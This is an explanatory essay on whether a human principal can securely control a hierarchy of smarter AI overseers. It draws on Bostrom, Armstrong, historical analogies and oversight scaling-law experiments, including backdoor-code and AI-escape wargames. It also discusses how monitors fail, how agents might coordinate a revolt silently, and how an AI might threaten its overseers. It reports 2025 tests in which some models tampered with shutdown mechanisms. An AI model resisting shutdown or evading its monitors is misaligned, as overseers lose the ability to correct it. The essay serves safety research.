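# Whether a Less Intelligent Human Can Stay Securely in Charge of a Hierarchy of Smarter Machines

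## A chain of machine overseers with a human at the top

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does, make sense of what they see, and step in when something goes wrong. This is easiest when the people know the task better than the machine does. When the machine is more capable, one proposal is to use a chain of overseers, which are humans or machines whose job is to check the work and conduct of another. A person oversees a machine slightly more capable than a human, that machine oversees another slightly more capable again, and so on until the chain reaches systems whose work no person could follow. The person or small group at the top is usually called the principal. The principal is the least capable member of the chain and has the final say over all of it. It is an open question whether such a chain could stay secure for years.

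### Where direct supervision runs out

Supervising a machine by checking its work requires a checker who can recognise a wrong answer. Theoretical physicists reached the limits of this method in the autumn of 2026. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists, each with a definite answer and typically taking a world expert a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that could search the literature and write its own programs, got 49 of them right without hints. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they rechecked with the specialists' help, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. A supervisor who trusted the original answer key would have replaced correct answers with wrong ones. The team also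 doubts that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set, so a single supervisor probably could not have checked all the answers.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit of six standard sets of physics questions, has more mixed implications. In the three sets drawn from public sources, physicists examined questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They traced 148 of 152 cases to a flawed question, a wrong reference answer or bad grading. Many of these errors have nothing to do with the limits of human understanding. For example, one automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, an equal quantity. A set on condensed matter theory is better evidence of such limits, because experts had written its questions specially and the grader stayed the same before and after the audit.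 Of its 50 questions, 29 still needed repair. With those repaired and one more dropped, the model's average score rose from 61 to 87 per cent.

Someone can eventually verify the answer to each of these problems, but Chandra and colleagues still think human experts are necessary for choosing what to work on. In mathematics, a computer can check every line of a formal proof, but people still have to check what the proof proves. OpenAI submitted a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, exists. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak. The committee of five physicists wrote stronger tests of its own, and the proof passed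 them. The physicists kept up with the machine by leaving the steps to a computer and examining the statement themselves.

Human overseers are limited by time as well as understanding. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve each action once AI agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends that people make decisions at chosen points, with other AI systems helping to monitor the agents in between.

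Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger system, which is roughly how *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines it. Nested oversight repeats this process, with each system that passes its check becoming the overseer of a stronger one. The chain adds a command structure to nested oversight.

### Bostrom's institution design

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the best-known version, which he called "institution design", in a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) on how to give a machine the goals its makers intend. Bostrom starts from the premise that a firm or a state can behave like an agent, and that its goals depend on how its members are organised as well as on what they want. A project might therefore build a superintelligent system out of many agents, organised so that the whole system pursues the intended goals.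 His example uses emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, because these would begin with human-like motives.

The project wants to make its emulations smarter but worries that enhancement will corrupt their motives. It therefore enhances only a few at first, and a review panel of their unenhanced peers studies them. If the panel is satisfied that their motives have survived, the project extends the enhancement to the other agents and starts another round from the new level. If the panel finds corruption, the project stops enhancing the affected agents and excludes them from important decisions. It can also pause them or roll them back to an earlier, trusted version. The corrupted agents may have gained some advantage by then, but Bostrom hopes that being a small minority inside an institution run by other agents will stop them from seizing power. After many rounds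 the population could be far more capable than at the start, although each panel has only had to judge agents slightly more capable than its own members.

The tests are the weak point, because a panel can try them out only on minds of a kind it already knows and must then apply them to minds outside that range. Bostrom suggests small steps and long trials, and admits that both would slow a project down, perhaps fatally if it has competitors. He also suggests keeping unmodified originals on the panel while the agents they once approved go through several further enhancements, with the option of reverting those agents later. Keeping the originals works against the purpose of small steps, which is to keep reviewer and reviewed close in ability. After ten enhancements, an original is ten steps behind the agents it reviews and may no longer understand them, even though enhancement has not corrupted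 its own motives.

A second difficulty is that an agent as clever as a human can plan, so it might behave well throughout the trial and hide its real goals. Bostrom's response is to make the testing continuous, with agents at each level of capability permanently monitoring agents at a somewhat higher level. This turns the panels into a chain that starts with the human principal, whom Bostrom describes as "relatively dumb and slow".

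As a crude simplification, capability can be treated as a single number, with c₀ for the principal and c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ for the machines, in rising order. The capability gap is the difference between an overseer and whatever it oversees. Under direct supervision, the principal faces the whole gap, cₙ − c₀. The chain divides it into n smaller gaps, beginning with c₁ − c₀, and each overseer faces only one. The total is unchanged, and the drawback is that whatever the principal learns about the top system has come through n − 1 intermediaries.

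This only works if the steps can be small. Bostrom points out that artificial agents might make large leaps in ability after seemingly minor changes to their algorithms, and one such leap would leave some overseer with a gap in ability too large to manage. Artificial agents might also lack the social emotions and unconscious body language that make people easier to read, but their motives could be simpler than ours and explicitly written down. Bostrom leaves open whether the method suits emulations or artificial agents better, and warns that the extra parts could create new ways to fail.

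### The demented king

The human principal is at the bottom of the capability hierarchy, which ranks people and machines by ability, but at the top of the power hierarchy, which ranks them by who may command, pause or undo whom. Bostrom compares the principal to "a demented king who reigns over an incompetent court". The court oversees a mediocre administration, which governs a capable people, so each level is less able than the one it commands. Even a Nobel laureate would be the demented king, because the comparison is with the machines.

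Bostrom also compares the arrangement to the brain, where an evolutionarily ancient part keeps the much cleverer neocortex busy with feeding and copulation. This comparison is gentler but arguably misleading, because the old brain controls the neocortex by supplying its wants and doesn't need to inspect its work, whereas the king in his other comparison has to find out what his court is doing. Bostrom calls the whole arrangement an inverse meritocracy, in which the less capable rule the more capable.

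### Armstrong's earlier chain

Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain of AIs in a 2007 paper and summarised it for a mailing list the following March in *Chaining God* (Armstrong 2008). At each step, the advanced AI and a series of progressively less intelligent minds, ending with humans, check whether that AI deserves trust. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong wrote that this turns the hard problem of friendliness, or how to build an AI that is good for people, into "the somewhat easier problem of trust".

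Armstrong thinks people are hopeless at predicting what certain decisions will lead to but rather good at judging whether a given result is acceptable. In this scheme, the AI therefore works out the likely consequences of a moral system, and people say whether they would want them. The physics results reflect poorly on human judgement, but they concern matters of fact, and no specialist knows better than people themselves what sort of world they want. However, people would be judging the AI's description of that world.

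Armstrong granted that the idea of limited humans guiding a supremely intelligent machine "seems ridiculous", but argued that it could work. He called the procedure political, because the outcome depends on what decisions people make along the way and how they make them. He also called it imperfect, because it aims for a very good future rather than the best one. He asked readers to help with the paper's list of ways it could be wrong.

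TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, in *AGI Chaining*, a wiki entry on the proposal, set out what Armstrong would have people do when the chain fails:

- If any level proves untrustworthy, or reports that it is, people gather diagnostic information and start from scratch.
- If the chain passes its checks and then misbehaves, they also start again.
- If it refuses to shut down and can make the refusal stick, they can only negotiate and hope.
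- If it breaks invisibly, "we're probably doomed".

Starting again only fixes failures that somebody notices. It is also slow, because each AI must stay simple enough for its maker to understand, and every restart goes back to a first AI that a human can comprehend. An AI in the chain might eventually report that the chain is holding back further progress. The people in charge would then have to accept either that limit or an AI they cannot trust.

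### What exists in 2026

The lowest links of such a chain are already in use. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning about them. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that a monitor that detects worrying behaviour can trigger an automatic safeguard or escalate the case, meaning pass it up to a person for review.

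Longer chains exist in research systems. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) presents a health-care system in which AI agents on several tiers review one another's reasoning and escalate some cases to a clinician. The agents were often very confident when they escalated. In most escalated cases where their stated confidence was above 0.90, the system had rated the risk as high or critical. Escalating risky cases even when the agents are confident seems sound, because an agent that is confidently wrong would never escalate out of doubt. But the clinician is there as an expert, so this is not an inverse meritocracy.

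A reward model learns to predict which outputs people would prefer, so that its scores can train other models. Recursive reward modelling arranges reward models in a hierarchy that ultimately depends on human judgement. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) counts this method among the main methods of scalable oversight, but concludes that there is too little evidence to rank them for agents in everyday use.

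Bostrom's full structure does not exist yet. It would need a long series of machines in order of ability, each watching one somewhat stronger than itself, whereas the usual monitor today is another frontier agent. It would also need panels of unmodified originals with the authority to revert their successors, and years of operation to show that it works. Current guidance leans towards loosening control as trust grows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* would let developers relax approval requirements for agents that have shown themselves reliable. Bostrom's point about tests applies here, because a good record is evidence of reliability only within the range of ability in which the agent earned it.

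### What "secure" would have to mean

Bostrom raised the main objection himself. If the humans discovered that most of the superintelligent agents were corrupt and tried to roll back many of the past enhancements, the agents who stood to lose would be far cleverer than the people giving the order. Bostrom asked "whether such an inverse meritocracy could remain stable" in that situation. Judging by human societies, he thought stability was implausible, but he found the matter less clear for a society that runs as software, where overseers could have powers over their subordinates that no police force has ever had.

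In that story, the humans have already found the corruption and decided to act. A chain could fail well before then, without any revolt. For the chain to stay secure, the principal must be able to tell when something is wrong, keep checking, and be able to act on the results. The difficulty is doing all three for years while the machines improve. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) defines human oversight in similar terms, as the capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also separates monitoring from intervention.

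The first condition, being able to tell that something is wrong, depends as much on the intermediaries as on the principal's intelligence. Bostrom left open, in a note, how many levels an overseer must inspect to know that the agents it supervises are properly supervising others. The second condition concerns only the person, so it can lapse without anyone noticing while every machine behaves perfectly. Bostrom's objection addresses the third condition, but things other than clever subordinates can also weaken it.

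The Yang–Mills committee is a small example. Its members were able to recognize that the first formal statement was too weak, they looked closely enough to find this out, and they had the power to withhold the material until they had finished. Withholding it caused a good deal of controversy. On 25 November 2026, Douglas and colleagues released everything they had left, marked as unassessed. They still defended a short hold as valuable, but had decided that a group like theirs should not set such a policy for itself.

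## Whether the less capable can keep power over the more capable

In Bostrom's test case, the humans find most of the superintelligent agents corrupt and order a rollback. Nobody could revert a million agents by hand, so the order has to pass along the chain, with each level reverting the agents it directly oversees. Whether this works depends on where the corruption is. If enhancement is the cause, the least enhanced agents are the most likely to be uncorrupted, and they are also the ones who answer directly to the humans. The rollback can then start with them and work outwards, so each level has to overpower only the next, and the humans never face the most intelligent agents themselves. But if one level refuses or falsely reports success, the rollback can't reach the levels beyond it until the level that oversees it replaces it. Bostrom adds in a note that power might also corrupt the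 agents who rule such a hierarchy, and that corruption would start at the levels closest to the humans.

### Rulers who knew less than their servants

Bostrom concedes that the most capable people do not always rise to the top of human societies, but adds that "we are not literally ruled by chimpanzees either". Even modest gaps in knowledge between rulers and their officials have caused trouble. The German sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, compared a political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing experts. He thought this held whether the master was a monarch, a parliament or a whole people with the right to dismiss its officials. Officials widen the gap by keeping what they know secret.

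Weber's example from Prussia is close to the rollback case. Frederick the Great issued scornful decrees about abolishing serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Nobody rebelled or disputed his right to issue them. Weber thought an absolute monarch had less control over his officials than a constitutional one, because the absolute monarch learned about his realm only from those officials, while a constitutional king could also listen to public critics.

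Weber thought the master still had some power over expert officials. Rulers played experts off against one another in councils and demanded their opinions in writing. They could also replace an awkward official easily, because others were waiting for promotion. And he denied that being indispensable makes anyone powerful, since slaves were indispensable wherever they did most of the work. Similarly, a human principal could depend heavily on machines without necessarily having to obey them.

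Child monarchs are a closer match for Bostrom's demented king. Louis XIV inherited the French throne in 1643, at the age of four. His mother and Cardinal Mazarin governed for him, and he took over the government himself when Mazarin died in 1661. Edward V of England inherited at twelve, in 1483, but within three months his uncle and protector, Richard, had taken the crown. A child monarch depends on adults who prefer him to the alternatives, such as a regent whose own authority comes from the boy, or nobles who distrust the regent. It also helps that everyone at court knows he will grow up and remember who served him well. A human in charge of smarter machines won't grow more capable as a child does, and the machines will keep getting smarter.

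### The gorilla problem

All these rulers at least belonged to the same species as their servants. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. He calls this the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", as Russell puts it in a passage quoted in Transpolitica's online essay *The Control Problem*. The essay points out that people have controlled stronger animals with tools, numbers and cunning, and asks what we could use against creatures that are also more intelligent than us.

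The gorilla comparison is a good guide to what happens when nobody has made arrangements to stay in charge. The gorillas' ancestors didn't design humans and never had authority over them to lose. Bostrom uses the same comparison in his preface, then names the one advantage people have: "we get to build the stuff". An inverse meritocracy is an attempt to use that advantage while people still have it. Better evidence on whether such an arrangement can work comes from institutions built to keep the less expert, or the less heavily armed, in charge.

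### Soldiers who obey civilians

Democracies put armed professionals under the command of unarmed amateurs. The United States does this through a short chain of delegation. According to *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security*, the public delegates authority to the government, which delegates the use of force to the military. In *Armed Servants*, the political scientist Peter Feaver treats the civilian executive as a principal and the military as its agent. He argues that the military's obedience always depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour.

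According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, the more burdensome monitoring is, the less intrusively civilians monitor officers. Less intrusive monitoring detects less, so officers have more reason to pursue their own goals, which Feaver calls shirking. Shirking includes outright disobedience, foot-dragging, and leaks to the press meant to undercut a policy.

In a crude model, an officer gains g by shirking. Civilians notice the shirking with probability p and punish what they notice with probability q, and an officer who is punished loses L. The officer obeys if p × q × L is greater than g. Because the three terms multiply, even a severe punishment won't deter the officer if civilians never notice shirking, or if they always notice it but dare not punish it.

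The second of these is a problem even for presidents. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare two cases in which they see little doubt that insubordination occurred: Douglas MacArthur's defiance of Harry Truman during the Korean War, and Colin Powell's blocking of Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly in the armed forces. Both presidents had the same formal power and knew what was happening, but Truman dismissed MacArthur, whereas Clinton kept Powell on and settled for a compromise.

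Incentives are only part of the explanation, as Feaver himself came to stress. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) describes the basic puzzle as how to have a military strong enough to protect society and obedient enough not to threaten it. Looking back over thirty years, he concludes that norms matter a good deal, above all the norm that civilians "have the right to be wrong". An officer who is sure that an order is foolish is still supposed to carry it out, even though the officer may well be right.

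A chain of machines would need something like this norm. If agents obey a rollback order only when they agree with it, the order is useless, because corrupt agents will disagree and sound ones may too. But the norm is part of the officers' own values, and in Bostrom's test case the values of most of the agents have already gone wrong. So the military precedent supports the chain best while its agents are still well motivated, and after that only surveillance and punishment are left.

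### Legislatures that wait for complaints

A legislature can't follow everything its agencies do, but McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that it doesn't need to. They distinguished "police patrols", in which Congress looks for problems itself, from "fire alarms", in which it waits for others to report them. Magazinnik explains the reasoning in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a course at MIT. Patrols take time because Congress has to read documents, commission studies and hold hearings. To set up fire alarms, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the standing to challenge decisions in court, and they then monitor the agencies. Legislators want re-election, so they prefer fire alarms, which take almost none of their time and direct them to problems their voters care about. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded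 that Congress could have its agencies well under control even when it appeared inattentive.

This is encouraging for a principal who doesn't understand the work. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) argues that a principal who knows less than the agency can still take cues from the media, interest groups and constituents. A farmer, for example, can tell that a new rule has ruined her without knowing how the ministry drafted it.

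Fire-alarm oversight works because people outside the agency feel the harm, recognise it and have a reason to complain. They are often experts too. Weber thought that only businesses knew more about their own field than officials did, because a firm that gets its facts wrong can fail. Human outsiders would have no such advantage over superintelligent agents. They could report bad results, but a corrupt agent that behaves well until it is ready to act would produce none before then. Other machines would have to do some of the monitoring.

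There is also a dispute about how passive the agencies are. In Magazinnik's account, the political scientist Rachel Potter objects that agencies respond to the procedures their principals set up and have the advantage of moving first. More than 2,400 pages of American health-care legislation left open whether women would have to pay for contraception, and the Department of Health and Human Services settled the matter with a rule. Whoever fills in the details holds considerable power, and a principal who relies on much cleverer agents will leave them many details to fill in.

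The same lectures offer a reason to expect better of machines. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argue that governments can't match private pay, so they reward officials for becoming experts by giving them discretion. That reward appeals only to officials with strong views about policy, so the government ends up with experts who have agendas. A developer doesn't have to give a machine discretion to make it capable. If machines are given discretion anyway, it will be because doing so is convenient.

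### Who oversees the overseers

None of these precedents has many levels. *Oversight and Hierarchies* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) models a longer chain with an ignorant principal at the top, and its results are more relevant to Bostrom's design than most of the history is. In the model, an agent chooses how hard to work. Each overseer can spend resources to find out what the agent did, and then keeps or fires whoever is directly below. The principal sees only whether the policy succeeded and who fired whom.

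With no overseers, the principal's best rule is to keep the agent after a success and fire it after a failure. The agent then works hard only if W ≥ k/ω, where W is the value of keeping the job, k is the cost of effort and ω measures how much effort raises the chance of success. When success is mostly luck, ω is small and the agent slacks. A single overseer offers limited help and can even lead the agent to slack when the simple rule would have made it work hard. Two or more can do better, because the second makes it credible that the first will reward effort and punish idleness. Further overseers can also help if the highest one remains uncertain enough about the outcome to investigate.

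More information can make the chain worse. If overseers learn whether the policy succeeded before they decide whom to keep, none of them investigates. Each can save the effort and keep or fire based on the result, as the principal would.

So a chain of overseers can serve a principal who knows almost nothing. However, Landa and Le Bihan assume that the levels don't collude and that a dismissal always takes effect, and both assumptions are in doubt in the rollback case.

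### A police force made of software

Bostrom answers the historical objection by arguing that software would give supervisors powers no human ruler has had. He imagines one highly trained police agent for every two ordinary workers, one special-police agent for every two police agents, and so on up the hierarchy. A supervisor can record everything its subordinates say and do, while they receive only what it chooses to transmit. It can reward, punish, pause or delete a subordinate, or return it to an earlier state. It might also be able to read a subordinate's internal monologue and adjust its emotions directly.

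Many of the problems described above look different in this setting. Weber's officials kept secrets from the king, whereas here the supervisor has the secrets. Frederick's officials could delay a decree, but the supervisor can pause an agent without its cooperation. In the earlier inequality, p and q could both be close to one. The supervisor can also test subordinates before any real disloyalty occurs, by putting them in a simulation and offering them a place in a conspiracy. A real conspirator looking for recruits would then have to worry that any candidate might think the offer was a test, or be part of one.

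Copying makes such tests more powerful, because a supervisor can start the same stored mind many times, tempt it differently each time and learn how it tends to react. Bostrom thinks this could give high confidence in an emulation's reliability, though that confidence fades as the running copy gains experience and becomes less like the version that passed the tests. A clever emulation may also guess that it is in a simulation, so its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of what it would do when it believed the stakes were real.

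Bostrom thinks that with all these advantages the structure might be stable even if each level of supervisors is somewhat less intelligent than the level below it. A few humans with root access, meaning full administrative control of the computers, might then control the whole structure. He compares it to "a rather horrible North Korean labor camp". If the agents have moral status, he suggests using volunteers who may withdraw at any time, housing them comfortably, and storing any that the project terminates, with a promise to restart them later under better conditions. Treating the agents this way would rule out at least one of the more effective tools of control, because the right to withdraw would be meaningless if supervisors could make subordinates afraid of being halted.

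### What the police would cost

If each level has r overseers per agent, a workforce of N agents needs rN overseers, who need r²N overseers of their own, and so on. The total number of overseers, as a share of the workforce, is r + r² + r³ and so on. If r is less than 1, this never exceeds r/(1−r), however many layers there are. With Bostrom's ratio of one overseer to two agents, the limit is 100 per cent, or one overseer for each worker. With one overseer for every ten agents, it is about 11 per cent. With one for every agent, each new layer needs as many overseers as there are workers, so the total grows without limit as layers are added.

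Using fewer overseers has a drawback. With one overseer for every ten subordinates, a hierarchy with a million workers at the bottom narrows to a single agent in six layers, while with one for every two it takes about twenty. If both hierarchies have to cover the same range of ability, the gap in ability between layers is more than three times as large in the shorter one, and each overseer has to watch ten subordinates instead of two. But the taller one puts far more intermediaries between the humans and the workers, which gives errors more places to build up.

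Bostrom notes that the overhead falls if the less intelligent supervisors need less computing power. If each layer's agents need only half as much as those they oversee, even one-to-one supervision adds no more than 100 per cent. But the overhead rises if supervisors also have to inspect their subordinates' subordinates. For example, an overseer that can properly watch only two agents could take on just one direct subordinate and that subordinate's one subordinate. Supervision would then be one to one, and unless supervisors need less computing power than the agents they oversee, the overhead would grow without limit as layers are added.

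Bostrom judges that a well-funded project without close competitors could accept a computing overhead of 100 per cent. It could also save time by developing the police alongside the machines they will supervise. A small project, or one in a tight race, might not have the computing power or the time. This is less of a problem in the human precedents, since making generals answer to a minister doesn't usually cause a country to lose a war.

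### How the police could fail

Bostrom suggests ways artificial agents might differ from people, and some of them would weaken these controls. A punishment button only threatens an agent that minds being punished, and an agent without fear might take gambles that people would refuse. If a subordinate's ability suddenly jumped, its supervisor might still have a complete record of its thoughts but be unable to follow them, which would lower p.

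His most awkward point is that superintelligent agents might coordinate a revolt without communicating. He imagines a totalitarian state that every citizen hates but that survives because nobody gains by revolting alone. His police force would work in much the same way, by catching conspirators when they talk to one another. But superintelligent agents might each work out how the others would respond in a given situation, and they could then all act at the same moment without having sent a message. One-way glass would not help against such a plot. If agents can do this, the large number of subordinates becomes a danger, and the low ratio of police to subordinates, which keeps the resources needed for policing small, also leaves each supervisor badly outnumbered.

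However, Bostrom points out that the agents would start with no power. Human conspirators usually begin with friends, money or weapons that the state never gave them.

Experiments can partly show whether real systems would resist the buttons. In tests during 2025, researchers gave language models a task and then warned them of a coming shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the task, in some cases after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. How often they did so varied greatly with the model and the wording. Resisting didn't require a plan for taking power, because pursuing the task was enough. The models could also reach the mechanism from their working environment, which Bostrom's design would not allow. The tests are therefore evidence against relying on an agent's willingness to stop, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an agent could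 defeat a control that it can neither see nor touch.

### When the checks fail together

Rost (2026) poses a harder test for the human precedents in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, arguing that theories of government take for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Central banks show how this comparability helps with oversight. They publish their minutes and testify before legislators, and their leaders can be replaced through the appointments process. Legislators have economists on their staff and can see whether inflation is on target. Even if a bank's reasoning is obscure, it can therefore be held to account and its leaders replaced, and if one check is weak, the others still work.

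Rost expects these checks to weaken together when an agent far exceeds its overseers in every relevant respect. Overseers can read the agent's reasons, question its testimony or decide that it deserves a penalty only if they can judge its performance for themselves. Once they lose that ability, they lose all three checks, and adding a fourth that relies on the same ability would not help much.

The same applies to stepping down, as the Roman dictatorship shows. Cincinnatus took emergency command in 458 BC, resolved the crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once, although the law allowed him six months. Rost attributes the institution's success to the dictator's limited advantage over everyone else, and to his place in a community that expected him to resign and could punish him if he stayed. A superintelligent agent might lack both restraints.

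Unlike Bostrom's case, Rost's concerns a single superintelligent system with a limited constitutional role, whose human overseers face the whole capability gap at once. Rost acknowledges that several systems checking one another might do better on some counts, and classes the failures of accountability and correction among those that technical progress might cure. In a working chain, each overseer is comparable in capability to the agents it oversees, even though the two ends are far apart. But a rollback happens when the chain has stopped working. If most of the agents are corrupt, the principal can no longer trust the intermediaries to say which ones are sound and has to judge with much less help, so Rost's argument applies in full.

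### Loyalty over very long periods

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, are far more optimistic about stability. They argue that once AI can do everything a human can, it will be feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Digital error correction can preserve a description of the goals, or a whole mind that holds them, with practically no loss, and copies in many places protect it from accidents. When a hard decision comes up, the institution can consult a fresh copy of the original mind, which has had no chance to drift. It can also ask many copies with slightly different experiences and take a majority vote, which removes effectively random drift.

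Some jobs need a long memory, which rules out frequent resets. For these, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose supervision and repeated testing by AI systems with less context. These supervisors might not be able to tell whether each action was good, but they could still prevent catastrophic ones. This modest version of the inverse meritocracy is plausible because stopping a disaster often takes less understanding than doing the job well.

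Their conclusion depends on two large assumptions. The first, which they suspect is true, is that people could work out how to give AI systems the intended goals, given enough time and effort. The second is that an institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. They also have roughly human-level AI in mind, not superintelligence. In Bostrom's test case, the first assumption has already failed. Fresh copies of a sound original would still be very valuable in that case, because a rollback needs a trustworthy version to restore. But having those copies doesn't settle whether anyone would be able to restore them.

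Keeping an institution loyal to its goals is also different from keeping a person in charge of it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow for an institution that is stable against everything except the decisions of certain people, which fairly describes what the principal wants. But if every other route to change is closed, a corrupt agent's best remaining way to change the institution is to persuade or frighten the principal. Transpolitica lists promises and threats to human overseers among the ways an AI might escape confinement.

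Speed makes stability even harder to maintain. In one of Bostrom's notes, Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, considers a digital society that runs a thousand times faster than ours, so that a hierarchy lasting a thousand of its years would last only one of ours. Someone who hoped to live out a natural lifespan beside this society would need it to remain stable for 50,000 of its own years. If the risk of catastrophe were only 0.01 per cent in each of those years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 99 per cent. Within ten calendar years, it would already be about 63 per cent. These figures assume that the risk stays constant, and a society that gradually improved its own stability would do better.

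### Keeping the title and losing the influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could also lose control without any corrupt agents. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if every citizen can still vote. Losses in one area can spread to others, because economic power tends to bring influence over politics and culture.

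Weber's remark about slaves is a partial answer, since being needed has never guaranteed power. But slaves lacked the legal rights and organisations through which workers and voters have turned their usefulness into influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe people who have those rights but are losing the usefulness that supports them. Their argument rests on mechanisms, and nobody knows how quickly these would operate.

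Rost describes how authority might pass from humans to machines. Legislatures see a machine do well in one field and reasonably give it authority over another. In a crisis it acts beyond its mandate, succeeds, and receives approval afterwards. Boundaries between fields are vague, and a capable system will keep finding connections across them. People may properly authorise each step, but after enough steps humans have little left to decide.

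This changes the rollback case, because the humans may still have root access and a loyal police force but find the consequences of giving the order too severe. Transpolitica similarly argues that many people would resist cutting the power to a dangerous system because doing so would disrupt transport, food production and health care. A principal in that position resembles Clinton with Powell more than Edward V with his uncle, since the principal still has authority but would do too much damage by using it.

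Rost's bounded system would need fresh authorisation at regular intervals, much as a Roman dictator's command ran out after six months. Those who want the machine to continue would have to get it renewed, but a legislature that can't do without the machine will renew its mandate every time. Regular partial rollbacks would be a better test of human control. If the humans returned some agents to an earlier version and worked without the newer versions for a while, they would find out whether a rollback order still worked and what they would lose if they had to give one in earnest.

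## How errors add up across levels and over years

Even if every agent in a chain would obey a rollback order, the chain could still fail because its overseers make ordinary mistakes. Suppose it has twenty levels and each does its job 99 per cent of the time. If the levels fail independently, all twenty do their jobs with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the chain fails almost one time in five. For the whole chain to work 99 per cent of the time, each level could fail only about once in 2,000 occasions instead of once in 100.

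This multiplication assumes that one miss anywhere makes the whole chain fail. That is reasonable for hidden corruption, because an overseer that wrongly approves a corrupt agent lets that agent judge the next one. It overstates the risk from mistakes that somebody notices in time, since people can then stop and start again, as Armstrong proposed. A bigger problem is that the 99 per cent figure is invented, and an overseer's real reliability depends on how much more capable the system it oversees is.

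### Oversight as a game with ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure that dependence by treating oversight as a game. An overseer, which they call the Guard, tries to stop a usually stronger system, the Houdini, from getting away with something. Both receive ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer's rating is G and the evader's is H, the overseer succeeds with probability

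p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50 per cent. An overseer 400 points behind succeeds one time in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

Skill at a particular game differs from general ability, so Engels and colleagues relate the two with a line in three pieces. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play at all, and small improvements don't help. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, then levels off. They tested this shape on a simple counting game in which whoever says "21" wins, and found all three pieces, with some deviations among the weaker models. They measured general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

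In nested oversight, every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to skill at both overseeing and evading. If D is the total gap in general ability and n is the number of equal steps, the chain succeeds with probability

P(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400)]^(−n)

Here a is the overseer's built-in advantage, meaning how far its rating exceeds the evader's when the two have the same general ability. For a total gap of 400 points, the formula gives:

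| Steps | No built-in advantage | 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 31% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 12% |

Without an advantage, an overseer has a 50 per cent chance against a system as able as itself. Smaller steps can't raise the chance at each step above that, and every extra step roughly halves the chance of succeeding at all of them. With a 400-point advantage, splitting the gap in two raises the chance of success at each step from 50 to 76 per cent, so the chance of succeeding at both is about 58 per cent (0.76 × 0.76). Even smaller steps bring the chance at each step closer to 91 per cent but never above it, so adding more steps soon lowers the overall chance.

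Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best when neither side has an advantage. When the overseer's advantage is overwhelming, the best number of steps grows with the gap, from about two for a gap of 400 points to about nine for 1,500. So Bostrom's small steps help only if catching a deception is easier than carrying one out, and even then it is possible to use too many.

### Four games between language models

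To find out how real models compare, Engels and colleagues had them play four games. The percentages are estimates for a whole chain across a 400-point gap, using the best number of steps:

- In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find the one hidden killer among them, and the overseeing side succeeds 13.5 per cent of the time.
- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and picks the correct side, with a success rate of 51.7 per cent.
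- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a working program and the overseer has to spot it, which gives 10.0 per cent.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and the monitor's side succeeds 9.4 per cent of the time.

The Debate figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In the other three games, a chain across this gap fails about nine times in ten. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US aircraft safety standard of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours.

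The trends are more encouraging than the absolute results. In every game except Backdoor Code, overseers gained more from general ability than evaders did, so additional steps became more useful as the gap grew. In Backdoor Code, evaders gained more because more capable models wrote working backdoors more often, but the working ones were no harder to detect.

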